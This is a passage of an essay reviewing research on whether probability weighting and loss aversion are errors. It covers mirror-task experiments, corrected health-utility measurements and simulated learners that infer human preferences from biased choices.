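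In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) pointed out that people who made no errors still showed the pattern, on average, in every mirror task. He also argued that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went. Only 10% consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries. Participants who made more errors also showed larger distortions in the lotteries, which low effort can explain but confusion about the mirrors cannot.

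The example of careless answers shows why the averages alone cannot settle the dispute. Oprea accepts that noise and a pull towards the middle of the scale may affect the answers, but he regards them as the shortcuts he wanted to measure, while his critics call them measurement error. Either way, a learner should not mistake them for what the user wants. It is harder to tell whether people who understand a lottery and think about it still distort the odds. Oprea's best evidence that they do so by mistake is the correlation between the two settings, which was about as strong among people who made no errors. But some people answer every question more carefully than others, and that alone could produce such a correlation.

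Experiments with simple pairs of options avoid the problem with price lists, because random answers push the results towards an even split. In Wu's experiment, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. However, only about half chose the 10% lottery, so they were not clearly risk-seeking even for unlikely gains. Ferdinand Vieider also used pairs and found that people made nearly identical choices with lotteries and mirrors.

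Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the distortions can appear without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory from general features of perception, such as judging amounts against a reference point, and wrote that it would lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker argues that finding the same features in riskless tasks supports their account. He traces much of the confusion to the word "preference". Oprea uses it to mean what would be best for a person by their own standards, while economists usually mean whatever the person chooses.

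Even if probability weighting is entirely an error, a learner needs the weighting function to predict people's choices and to avoid mistaking weighting for utility curvature. Oprea concludes that policy should not accommodate the distortions. Wakker replies that one has to measure them to remove them.

### Noisy perception and self-doubt

Noisy-coding models explain how a mind could distort probabilities without any special attitude to risk. When someone reads that a chance is 10%, their mind registers an imprecise signal of what the option is worth, and they combine it with a default, the value they would assume if they knew nothing about the particular option. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, model the signal as if it came from N random draws. If the default d counts for as much as n draws, a person with linear utility will on average treat a probability p as

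w(p) = k·p + (1 − k)·d, with k = N/(N + n)

For example, with a default of 50%, N = 12 and n = 4, k is 0.75, so the person treats a 10% chance as 20% and a 90% chance as 80%. If the problem becomes harder and N falls to 4, these become 30% and 70%. Shrinkage is sensible for someone who perceives probabilities imprecisely because it reduces their average error, just as the hierarchical estimates in the previous section improve on a user's own noisy answers, but an assistant that reads the 10% exactly has no reason to shrink it.

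This version gives a straight line, while estimated weighting functions are curved. Shrinking the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of the probability produces the curve:

ln[w/(1 − w)] = γ·ln[p/(1 − p)] + (1 − γ)·ln[d/(1 − d)]

This is Gonzalez and Wu's formula in another form, where γ and the default determine elevation. The average sensitivity of 0.68 and elevation of 0.98 in the meta-analysis of 812 estimates would correspond to a default of about 48%, close to even odds. The match is suggestive but proves little, because the same formula also describes a person who really wants to treat probabilities this way.

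Enke and Graeber ran online experiments with more than 3,000 people in all. After participants valued a lottery, they stated how certain they were, in percent, that its true value to them lay within a $1 window around their answer. They expressed some doubt in more than 80% of these decisions. The more doubt they expressed, the less their valuations responded to the probabilities. When they expressed none, the median valuation showed essentially no probability weighting.

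The same people made similar errors in tasks that don't involve preferences. When they had to work out a probability from evidence, those with more doubt gave answers closer to 50%. Harder problems increased both doubt and distortion. When Enke and Graeber wrote a lottery's odds as algebraic expressions or added a second stage of chance, the weighting curve became flatter. A learner that estimates γ from complicated questions may therefore overestimate the distortion in its user's simple choices.

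"50:50" can mean "I don't know". Enke and Graeber give an example from 2011 in *Cognitive uncertainty*, a summary for general readers. Intelligence officers told Barack Obama that the probability of Osama bin Laden being in a certain compound was between 30% and 95%, and he replied that it was a coin flip.

The measure of doubt doesn't separate different causes of doubt. A person may have trouble combining odds with prizes, which an assistant could do for them, or may not know how much they would enjoy the money, which it couldn't tell them. Complexity may lower valuations as well as pull them towards the middle. In three large experiments, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues found that most people undervalue options they find complex, in a way that neither risk aversion nor incorrect beliefs can explain. Someone might defend this caution as a reasonable policy towards offers they can't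 fully assess.

### Letting people judge their own choices

People can also say which of their choices they regard as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first paid people to report which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, including standard axioms such as independence. The participants then chose between lotteries. Those whose choices broke a rule they had picked saw the conflict and could change their minds about the choices or the rule.

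Most participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment liked the axioms, and 60% selected all six. The experiment also included control rules to detect people who would accept any rule, and 64.5% of participants selected none of these. Many participants then revised their lottery choices to fit the axioms.

This is more direct evidence of someone's considered attitude than a mirror or a measure of doubt, because the person decides what counts as a mistake. It is weaker if the experiment itself persuades people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that such designs involve some "education" or "preaching", and that people may also break the axioms on purpose. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that many people kept breaking the axioms even after reading arguments for them. But Oprea cites experiments in which probability weighting and the Allais pattern both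 weakened without any argument, as people gained experience with the choices.

A learner also cannot infer how much risk a person wants just from knowing that the person accepts an axiom. Most of the money managers in the 1992 study broke independence by taking the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other. A manager who accepts independence could become consistent by taking the safer option in both problems or the riskier option in both, which imply very different attitudes to risk. The learner would have to see the revised choices, as in the procedure that Benjamin and colleagues used for retirement investments.

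### Three tests that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods of detecting faulty choices, using experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and perfect ability to optimise would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be worth taking for someone with limited time, even though a planner could do better. They argue that no evidence could prove that a person who fully understands the consequences has the wrong objectives, so tests should look for misunderstandings and failures to find the best option.

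In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online each made 20 choices. A typical risky choice was between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. In another version, all the chances were a fifth as large, so the choice was between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's average payout in about half the choices and $1 below it in the rest, so a person who cared only about the average would take the sure amount about half the time.

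Participants who described the options before choosing took the sure amount in 74% of their choices. The share choosing the safer option was 15 percentage points lower when the chances were a fifth as large, although expected utility theory predicts the same choice in both versions. Economists call this difference the common ratio effect. Like the Allais pattern, it suggests that people are especially drawn to certainty.

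The first of the three methods checks whether people understand what they are choosing. Participants filled in a table with the chance and prize for each colour of ticket in a bag, and Bernheim and colleagues counted a choice as improvable if the table contained an error. In the second method, participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated low confidence as a warning sign. The third, pattern matching, uses Oprea's logic. Participants also chose between riskless options that looked like the lotteries, and if the same pattern appeared there, it would count as error in both settings.

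| Method | How often people chose the sure amount | What this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 75% with a correct table, 67% with an incorrect one | Caution is not due to error |
| Asking about confidence | 78% at a confidence of 50 or more, 43% below 50 | Taking the risk is the error |
| Pattern matching | 76% with risk; 64% chose its counterpart without risk | Caution is the error |

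A learner would reach very different conclusions depending on which method it used. The first would lead it to accept the user's caution as it is, the second to discard many of the risky choices and infer that the user is even more cautious, and the third to treat much of the caution as a mistake.

In the riskless tasks, where one option is plainly better, 97% of choices with a correct table were right, compared with 65% of those with an incorrect one. Checking understanding therefore helped to identify wrong choices, but about a quarter of them came with a correct table. A user who can repeat the odds and prizes accurately may still choose badly, so passing such a check does not show that a choice reflects their considered attitude.

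To find out what low confidence means, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 more people to rate eight possible reasons for it. The top reason suggested a faulty decision, such as not having understood the options, for only 22% of the risky choices. For half of them, a top reason was that the chosen option was risky. People who gamble know that they may lose, and they report this as a lack of confidence even if they would gamble again. Asking more precisely whether the choice was their best decision raised the 22% figure only to 38%.

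These results make it harder to treat self-doubt as a sign of error, but they don't overturn Enke and Graeber's finding that doubt predicts distorted valuations. Enke and Graeber measured people's doubt about a price, while Bernheim and colleagues measured their confidence in a choice between two options. In Bernheim and colleagues' risky choices, people with low confidence responded more strongly to changes in the odds and prizes, whereas in Enke and Graeber's valuations, people with more doubt responded less strongly to the odds.

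### What remained when people saw that there was no risk

Pattern matching had a different weakness, because people sometimes mistook riskless tasks for gambles. They described at least one option as risky in 12% of the riskless tasks for which they filled in the table before choosing. In those tasks, they chose the counterpart of the sure amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that there was no risk. Much of the apparent caution in riskless tasks therefore came from people who thought they were gambling and may have been expressing their real attitude to risk.

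Because Oprea could object that this format differed from his, Bernheim and colleagues ran another experiment with 1,200 people, using his kind of display and similar comprehension questions. When they added a prominent reminder that the mirrors involved no risk, participants chose the counterpart of the sure amount 53% of the time, close to the even split that correct choices would produce. Participants still chose the worse option in 27% of the riskless tasks, but they no longer erred much more often towards caution than away from it. In the lotteries, they still chose the sure amount 76% of the time.

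In the same experiment, participants who answered every comprehension question correctly chose the sure amount in 81% of the lottery tasks and its counterpart in 49% of the riskless ones. If wrong answers mainly reflected low effort, as Oprea argues, and low effort caused the distortions, these participants should have been less cautious than the rest in the lotteries as well, but they were slightly more cautious. In Oprea's own lotteries, by contrast, people who made more errors showed somewhat stronger distortions. The results may differ because noise affects price lists and pairs of options differently.

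A few people may also have been cautious in riskless tasks because they distrusted their own arithmetic. In another experiment, when the second of two options paid more, 93% chose it if only the first required a calculation, compared with 84% if only the second did. The effect was much weaker when the first option paid more. Someone who might have miscalculated faces a kind of risk, so avoiding it doesn't show that their caution towards real lotteries is a mistake.

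Bernheim and colleagues conclude that pattern matching does not credibly show that choices between lotteries are improvable. The choices may still be mistaken, because the test of understanding misses many errors and they found no reliable way to detect the rest. Their experiments covered only gains of up to $30, so they leave open whether loss aversion is an error and whether people would be as cautious with their savings.

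### Which choices a learner could discard

The best-supported filter is to exclude choices whose terms the user misunderstood. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that one might also exclude choices when people say they are unsure what the options are or what they lead to. This test is much narrower than a general confidence rating, and an assistant could apply it by asking the user to restate the probability and the prize before a large decision.

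Discarding the choices that participants misunderstood would leave most of the distortion in place. Participants filled in only 11% of the tables for risky choices incorrectly, and they were at least as cautious in the other 89%. A learner using only the correctly completed tables would still find a strong attraction to certainty, and the filtering would give it no evidence that this attraction was a mistake.

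The assistant could then put the conflict to the user. For the ticket, it might point out that the dealer's $75 is $15 less than the average payout and ask whether the user still wants to sell. Oprea notes that earlier studies found little change in how people value lotteries when they see the average payout. If the user sells anyway, they may have a settled preference for certainty, or they may still not have worked out how much risk they want to take. It might be more useful to describe ten such tickets, of which about nine would pay $100, and ask whether the user would sell them all for $750. Ten tickets together carry less risk relative to their value than one does, so a user could reasonably keep all ten but sell a ticket if they had only one.

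## Correcting stated preferences for distortion

An assistant that can ask its user about conflicting answers, as with the ten tickets, doesn't have to guess which one the user would stand by. But asking is often impossible. A patient may be unconscious when the decision is due, and a health service that values treatments for millions of people cannot interview them all. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a numerical correction for such cases in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*. The correction uses prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to advise them, which puts the narrow reading of a true risk attitude into practice.

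### The formula and a patient

Medical researchers often value a health state by asking patients for its probability equivalent, a method they call the standard gamble. The best outcome is full health, with a utility of 1, and the worst is death, with a utility of 0. Under expected utility, the health state's utility u equals the chance p of full health that the patient names.

In prospect theory, the answer also reflects probability weighting and loss aversion. The correction assumes that the patient takes the sure health state as the reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u, so the two options are equally good when

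w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u

Solving for u gives the corrected utility:

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)]

If the patient doesn't distort probabilities and λ is 1, this is just p again.

Suppose a patient finds their present state as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% risk of death. The uncorrected utility of that state is 0.90. With the 1992 parameters, the 90% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.712, the 10% risk of a loss has a weight of 0.170, and λ is 2.25. The corrected utility is 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or about 0.65. Full health is then a gain of 0.35 and death a loss of 0.65. The gain times its weight and the loss times its weight and λ both come to about 0.249, so the patient is indifferent, as assumed.

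A surgeon now offers the patient an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% risk of death, so its expected utility is 0.80. An adviser who uses the uncorrected figure of 0.90 will reject the operation, while one who uses the corrected figure of 0.65 will recommend it. The patient would also reject it, because they said they need a 90% chance of full health. The correction therefore overrides the patient's own choice in favour of an operation with twice the risk of death they found only just acceptable.

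The correction also changes the estimated benefit of a cure. Health economists multiply years of life by these utilities to get quality-adjusted life-years. Curing the patient's condition for 20 years adds 2 quality-adjusted life-years if the condition's utility is 0.90, and 7 if it is 0.65.

### What the figure of 0.65 depends on

The same answer of 90% leads to quite different utilities if the adviser changes one assumption at a time:

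| Assumption | Utility of the health state | Advice on the 80% operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 parameters, sure state as reference point | 0.65 | Operate |
| The same, but with λ = 1.31 | 0.76 | Operate |
| Correct for loss aversion only | 0.80 | Either |
| Correct for probability weighting only | 0.81 | Don't operate |
| 1992 parameters, death as reference point | 0.71 | Operate |
| 1992 parameters, full health as reference point | 0.83 | Don't operate |

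Correcting for only one of the distortions is not enough to justify operating. The adviser has to regard both as errors, and the evidence for that is unsettled, particularly for loss aversion, as discussed in the previous section.

The second row uses the lower of the two average estimates of λ from the meta-analyses. This estimate doesn't change the advice here, but it would for an operation with a 70% chance of success. In the last two rows λ has no effect, because the patient sees all the outcomes as gains or all of them as losses. The usual argument for taking the sure health state as the reference point is that people compare everything with whatever stays fixed while they adjust their answer.

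### Do the corrected answers agree?

Because expected utility doesn't describe people's answers, an analyst who assumes it can infer different utilities for the same health state from different questions. Suppose we also ask the patient how many years in their present state would be as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of 20 years in full health and a 10% chance of death. This time the gamble is fixed and the sure option varies, so the patient plausibly takes death as the reference point, in which case loss aversion plays no part. With the 1992 parameters, and each year of life counting equally, they would answer about 21.9 years. An analyst who assumes expected utility would infer a utility of 0.90 × 20/21.9, or 0.82, from this answer, compared with 0.90 from the first question. Replacing the probability of 0.90 with its weight of 0.712 gives 0.65, the same as the corrected answer to the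 first question.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this in 2001 on 48 people, each of whom gave five probability equivalents and five certainty equivalents. The uncorrected utilities differed systematically between the two methods, and the correction removed the difference. The result is more impressive because they used Tversky and Kahneman's published parameters and fitted nothing to their own participants.

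A larger test had mixed results. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) asked 65 economics students in Murcia about two health states, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. The students answered five types of question in five sessions at least a week apart. Three types compared a sure health state with a gamble between full health and death. In the other two, both options were gambles. For instance, students named the chance of full health that would be as good as a 35% chance of living in the health state. In both gambles, the alternative was death.

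The milder state involved some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. The utilities below follow from the median answers for 24 years in that state, counting each year equally:

| Comparison and what students adjusted | Median answer | Utility under expected utility | Corrected with 1992 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure state and gamble: chance of full health | 68% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
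| Sure state and gamble: years in the health state | 27 years | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Sure state and gamble: years in full health | 28 years | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Two gambles: chance of full health | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Two gambles: years in full health | 11 years | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The correction helped where one option was certain, shrinking the gap between the highest and lowest of those three utilities from 0.19 to 0.07. Where both options were gambles, the two methods agreed closely before the correction and less closely after it. The 1992 curve gives a 17% chance a weight of 0.24 and a 35% chance a weight of 0.34, so the smaller chance gets about 70% of the larger one's weight although it is only about half as likely. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that the 1992 curve overstates how much their students overweighted chances of 10% to 20%.

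Of the 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, across both states and all three durations, 44 showed a statistically significant difference under expected utility. The 1992 parameters reduced this to 33, and parameters estimated from the students' own answers to 15. The last figure overstates prospect theory's success, because the researchers chose those parameters to bring the methods together. A working-paper version, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), also tested rank-dependent utility, which left 40 significant differences even with fitted parameters. Correcting for probability weighting without loss aversion therefore did very little to reconcile the methods.

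The two methods agreed only when each year of life counted equally. When Bleichrodt and colleagues allowed later years to count for less, as most studies find they do, the methods differed significantly. This weakens the case for asking people to compare two gambles and leaving their answers uncorrected, which would save an adviser from having to measure weighting or loss aversion.

### Agreement on a doubtful number

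In the time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer time in worse health. This involves no risk, so probability weighting can't affect the answers, although loss aversion can. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) compared the time trade-off with the standard gamble. They measured loss aversion, probability weighting and the utility of life-years for each of 97 students in Rotterdam, and used these measurements to correct the answers from both methods.

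Before correction, the standard gamble gave higher utilities for all three health states, by 0.09 to 0.13. After correction, the gaps were between 0.01 and 0.04 and no longer statistically significant. When Lipman and colleagues fitted the Tversky-Kahneman formula to each student's probability weights and a power function to each student's utility, gaps of about 0.1 remained. A correction may therefore require measuring each person's own weights point by point, which few patients will put up with.

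Loss aversion also varies between people. The median λ in Rotterdam was 2, but a quarter of the students had a λ of 1 or less. If the patient resembles that quarter and has the 1992 weights, their health state has a utility of 0.81 and they are right to refuse the 80% operation. An adviser who applied the standard λ of 2.25 would tell them to have the operation.

The corrected values were also surprisingly low. The mildest state involved only slight problems with walking and with usual activities. The correction lowered its average utility in the standard gamble from 0.75 to 0.51, while the official Dutch value is 0.876. Taken literally, 0.51 means that a person in this state should accept an operation with a 52% chance of curing these slight problems and a 48% chance of killing them. Hardly anyone would accept that advice, and I would not expect defenders of the correction to give it.

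Lipman and colleagues see the low values as a reason for further research, and note that their participants were young and healthy. Two methods can agree because both now measure the right thing, or because the same correction has adjusted both too much.

Corrected utilities may not apply to other kinds of decision either. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility*, used simple measurements to predict how people would rank and choose between more complex options. Prospect theory predicted better than expected utility when the options involved risk, but not when they involved trade-offs over time. A utility corrected for a decision about surgery could mislead an adviser comparing a treatment that helps early with one that helps later.

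### What the patient cares about

Thoma accepts, for the sake of argument, that expected utility is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but still rejects the correction. Defenders of the correction can say that they respect a person's ends and override only a poor choice of means. This defence requires the adviser to know the person's ends and to have a better way of pursuing them than the person does, and Thoma doubts that either condition is met.

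People may care about features of a gamble that a list of outcomes leaves out, such as the anxiety of waiting. In the earlier example of a refused operation, the patient may also consider death in surgery worse than death from their illness. Suppose their current state really has a utility of 0.65 and their choices aren't distorted. Death in surgery would then need a utility of −2.5 to explain why they demand a 90% chance of success, which is hard to believe. But any utility below −0.75 would make it correct to refuse an operation with an 80% chance of success, so this preference could reverse the advice even if it only partly explains the patient's demand.

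The same problem affects λ. If one patient cares more about losses and another only reacts to the wording, both may say 90%, and the formula gives both 0.65. Bleichrodt and colleagues anticipated this in 2001. They count a person's intrinsic reasons for minding a loss more as part of that person's utility, and correct only for reactions that change when the same decision is described differently. This suggests testing whether the patient still demands 90% when the operation is described in several ways. Thoma replies that the two attitudes are hard to separate in practice, and that ruling out ends that depend on the description is itself a judgment about what people may care about.

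### Value without risk neutrality

Thoma argues that even if the corrected figure does measure how much the patient values each outcome, it doesn't follow that they should maximise its average. Her example is a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally but prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. His cousin values cookies the same way but prefers the gamble. Neither seems irrational, and both can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. The Cookie Monster's utility function is then concave even though he values every cookie equally, because it reflects his caution as well as how much he values cookies.

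The patient's utility, like the Cookie Monster's, could be the square root of value. If they value their state at 0.65, its utility is then 0.81, so they can refuse the 80% operation without violating expected utility. An adviser who puts 0.65 directly into the calculation assumes that all the patient's caution is a mistake, and so treats them as risk-neutral when they may not be.

Defenders of the correction can cite a few studies in which utilities measured with prospect theory matched people's direct judgments of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another. Thoma considers this evidence encouraging but limited. It also counts only against her first objection. The more closely the corrected utility measures value alone, the less it can reflect the patient's attitude to risk, which strengthens her second objection.

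Thoma prefers to find the expected utility model that most closely fits a person's actual choices, so that the adviser changes as little as possible. If the patient has given only one answer, the closest fit is 0.90, which means no correction. With more answers, the fit depends on which questions the adviser asked, as in the earlier example where a 10% chance and a 90% chance implied opposite attitudes to risk. Her alternative defers more to the patient, but it brings back the inconsistency that the correction was meant to remove. She also notes that asking people how they would prefer to resolve a conflict largely removes the need to override them.

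### Buchak's case for weighting

In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that rational people can differ in a third respect besides how they value outcomes and how likely they think them. They also decide how much a chance of something better should count against the possibility of something worse. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, values a gamble with two outcomes at

u(worse) + r(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)]

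where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function. The algebra is that of rank-dependent utility. What differs is the interpretation, because r is part of how a person chooses to pursue their goals and does not represent a misperception of the odds.

One argument for expected utility is that maximizing it gives the best results on average over many gambles. Buchak's view is most persuasive for choices made only once, such as the patient's operation, because that argument has least force there. If the patient dies, it won't help them that most similar patients recovered.

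If we use the 1992 curve for gains as the patient's risk function and keep 0.65 for their state, the operation is worth 0.61, so they should refuse it. They should accept only if the chance of success is at least 85%. This threshold lies between the patient's own 90% and the fully corrected 65% because it includes probability weighting but not loss aversion. Her argument best suits people who consistently give extra weight to bad outcomes. The 1992 curve also overweights small chances of good outcomes, and being cautious about likely gains but reckless about unlikely ones looks less like a considered policy.

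Defenders of expected utility reply that weighting makes people's plans unstable. For example, the patient might first have to survive an infection, which they have a 35% chance of doing, and say beforehand whether they would want the operation afterwards. Planning to have it gives them a 28% chance of full health, which has a weighted value of 0.31. Planning to refuse gives them a 35% chance of living in their present state, which has a weighted value of 0.22. So they plan to have the operation. But if they survive, the operation will be worth 0.61 to them and their present state 0.65, so they will refuse. Under expected utility the operation is better at both times, because the chance of surviving the infection multiplies the value of both plans by the same amount.

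The reversal is a problem for Buchak's theory, though perhaps not a decisive one. Someone who evaluates a gamble as a whole can say that the situation has changed, because they have something certain to lose after the infection but not before it. They could also foresee the change and commit themselves in advance. An adviser who follows Buchak's theory would still have to choose between the patient's earlier and later preferences, and would give opposite advice depending on when the patient was asked.

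### Welfare from choices alone

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that does not require a model of people's underlying values. It compares the choices a person makes under different conditions, such as different descriptions of the same options. One option counts as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choices conflict, the method does not rank the two options.

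For the patient, the relevant conditions are the three possible reference points. With the 1992 parameters and a utility of 0.65 for their state, the smallest chance of success they would accept is:

| How the patient sees the decision | Smallest acceptable chance of full health |
|---|---|
| Risking their present life to gain full health | 90% |
| Gaining life or health compared with death | 85% |
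| Losing health or life compared with full health | 67% |

An operation with more than a 90% chance of success is unambiguously better than no operation, and one with less than a 67% chance is unambiguously worse. The 80% operation falls between these limits, so the patient's choices don't determine whether it would be good for them. The corrected threshold of 65% is just below this range.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an adviser to discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the patient had misread the third description, only the thresholds of 85% and 90% would remain, and the adviser should reject the operation. If they had misread the first two, the adviser should recommend it. Without such evidence, this approach gives the adviser no grounds for preferring either answer, and an unconscious patient can't provide any more evidence.

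## Simulated learners that assume the wrong model of the human

Nobody can check whether 0.65 is the right utility for the patient's health, because the only evidence is what the patient says and chooses. Researchers who design learning algorithms avoid this problem by replacing the person with a program. They set the program's utilities and how it distorts probabilities, use it to generate choices, and give a learner only those choices. They can then compare the utilities and distortions the learner infers with the ones they set.

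*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why real people can't easily replace the program. Experimenters can't give a person a single bias, since everyone has a mixture, and some biases are still unknown. To find out what a person really wants, experimenters would also have to interpret that person's choices or statements, and an error in doing so could hide the same error in the learner.

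### A robot among pedestrians

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Yi-Shiuan Tung and colleagues simulated a human who judges how a robot moves through corridors, doorways and open spaces with people in them. The robot has seven actions, such as going forward, slowing down or turning left. Pedestrians may respond differently each time, so they ran every action 50 times in each scene, which makes each action a lottery with 50 outcomes. They measured five things in each run: how close the robot came to a pedestrian, how much it made pedestrians change course, how far it got towards its goal, how smooth its path was and how many collisions it had.

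The programmed human scores an outcome by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results. Progress has the largest positive weight, 0.30, and collisions have the largest negative one, −0.25. The human then picks one action from each pair by the logistic rule.

One version of the human chooses by the average score. Two others follow cumulative prospect theory, the first with the 1992 parameters and the second with stronger distortions: powers of 0.80, a λ of 3 and weighting parameters of 0.50. Tung and colleagues used Prelec's weighting formula for both, but Tversky and Kahneman estimated the 1992 parameters for a different formula. The first profile therefore differs slightly from the median student of 1992, giving a 90% chance of a gain a weight of 0.78 instead of 0.71.

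If one of an action's 50 runs ends in a collision, and this is the worst outcome and counts as a loss, the first profile gives that 2% chance a weight of about 0.08 and the second about 0.14. A learner that ignores weighting might explain the first profile's caution about rare collisions by inferring that collisions are nearly four times as bad as they are. But the first profile gives a 40% chance of a collision an almost undistorted weight of 0.39. In a dense crowd, where collisions are more likely, the robot would therefore be far more timid than a human with this profile would want.

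Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the choices. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the five weights, while the other assumed prospect theory and estimated that theory's parameters as well as the weights. When the human went by the average score, the expected-utility learner did better because the other learner had to estimate extra parameters for no benefit. With both distorted humans, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better. Its errors fell steadily as it saw more choices, while those of the expected-utility learner stayed higher.

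The measure of error was regret, the difference in value between the action the programmed human would choose and the action the learner would choose, in scenes the learner had not seen. A learner can have low regret with the wrong parameters, because there are only seven actions and many combinations of parameters will lead to the same one. If most losses involve a collision, for example, too high a λ can make up for too small a collision weight. Tung and colleagues suggest that the prospect-theory learner can separate the reward from the attitude to risk, but they report only its regret, not how close its parameters came to the true ones.

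The standard of comparison also includes the distortions, so a learner with no regret would copy every detour that the programmed human would choose because of an overweighted 2% risk. Designers who consider overweighting a mistake would need to know how accurately the learner recovered the five weights, because a robot that corrected the mistake would use only those weights.

The expected-utility learner also assumed that utility was linear in the score, which made it risk-neutral. Some of its regret may therefore come from leaving out curvature or loss aversion, and a learner with curved utility but no probability weighting might have done better. Tung and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. They ran the simulation with five random seeds and no human participants.

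### Earlier programmed humans

Work on learning from biased planners began with temptation and false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) simulates people who walk through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. Some of them discount the future hyperbolically, so they may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but switch to the $100 once the 30 days are up. Such a person may set out for a vegetarian café but give in to temptation when they pass a doughnut shop on the way.

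The learner estimated the person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together. After seeing someone eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, it put the probability that they preferred the café at 0.59. A learner that ignored temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. When a person took a long route past a closed noodle shop, the learner inferred that they either were avoiding the doughnuts or wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. In the second case, as with the homeowner who misjudges the chance of a flood, a false belief can look like an unusual preference.

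In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) applied the approach to gains and losses. Their simulated humans crossed a grid with rewarding and harmful squares, where each move went in the wrong direction 7% of the time. In one test, the human had a prospect-theory value function that counted losses about twice as much as gains. A learner that assumed this kind of function predicted the probabilities of the human's moves with an average error of 0.015. A learner that assumed an exponential function, which can't curve one way for gains and the other way for losses, had an average error of 0.054.

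Both learners still reproduced the human's most likely path, so an observer who saw only that path could not have told which learner was wrong. Ratliff and Mazumdar also simulated passengers deciding whether to accept a taxi fare or wait for a lower one, using real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C. The learners predicted the passengers' decisions closely, but they started with the correct reference point and noise level. The results also revealed little about probability weighting, since the programmed humans differed in how they valued gains and losses. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to act with prospect theory's distortions instead of inferring the values behind them.

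In these studies, a designer had to write down each bias in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a neural network learn the biases from examples. They programmed 12 simulated humans to move around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were overconfident and thought the most likely result of a move was even more likely than it was, while others were underconfident and made the opposite error. Half of the 12 also chose their moves with random noise.

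The researchers scored each learner by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the goals the learner had inferred:

| How the learner explained the human's moves | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67% |
| Assumed noisy but unbiased choices | 80% |
| Learned the biases from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learned biases and goals together, starting from near-perfect choices | 86% |
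| Learned biases and goals together, with no such starting point | 3% |

The learner in the last row predicted behaviour better than the learner in the row above. When the human was perfectly rational, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 64%. But the goals it inferred earned 2.6% of the reward, compared with 88.5%. A developer who checked only how well the system predicted its user would have picked the learner that was much worse at inferring goals. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a person's goals can't be separated from their way of planning using behaviour alone.

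Learning the biases also introduced errors, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed unbiased choices, the score for the perfectly rational human rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact planner also scored 97.5% for the overconfident human without noise, so misjudged probabilities did almost no harm in that case. When the overconfident human was also noisy, assuming perfect choices reduced the score to 7%.

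Distorted probabilities may matter more in other tasks than in these grids. Here, a learner can score well once it has found the best square, because it can plan its own route there. A financial adviser has to estimate how much better one outcome is than another, and an error about probabilities changes that estimate.

### When biased choices reveal more

Chan and colleagues simulated humans with eight kinds of bias in small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions. When the learner knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds, at some strength, made the human's behavior reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behavior did.

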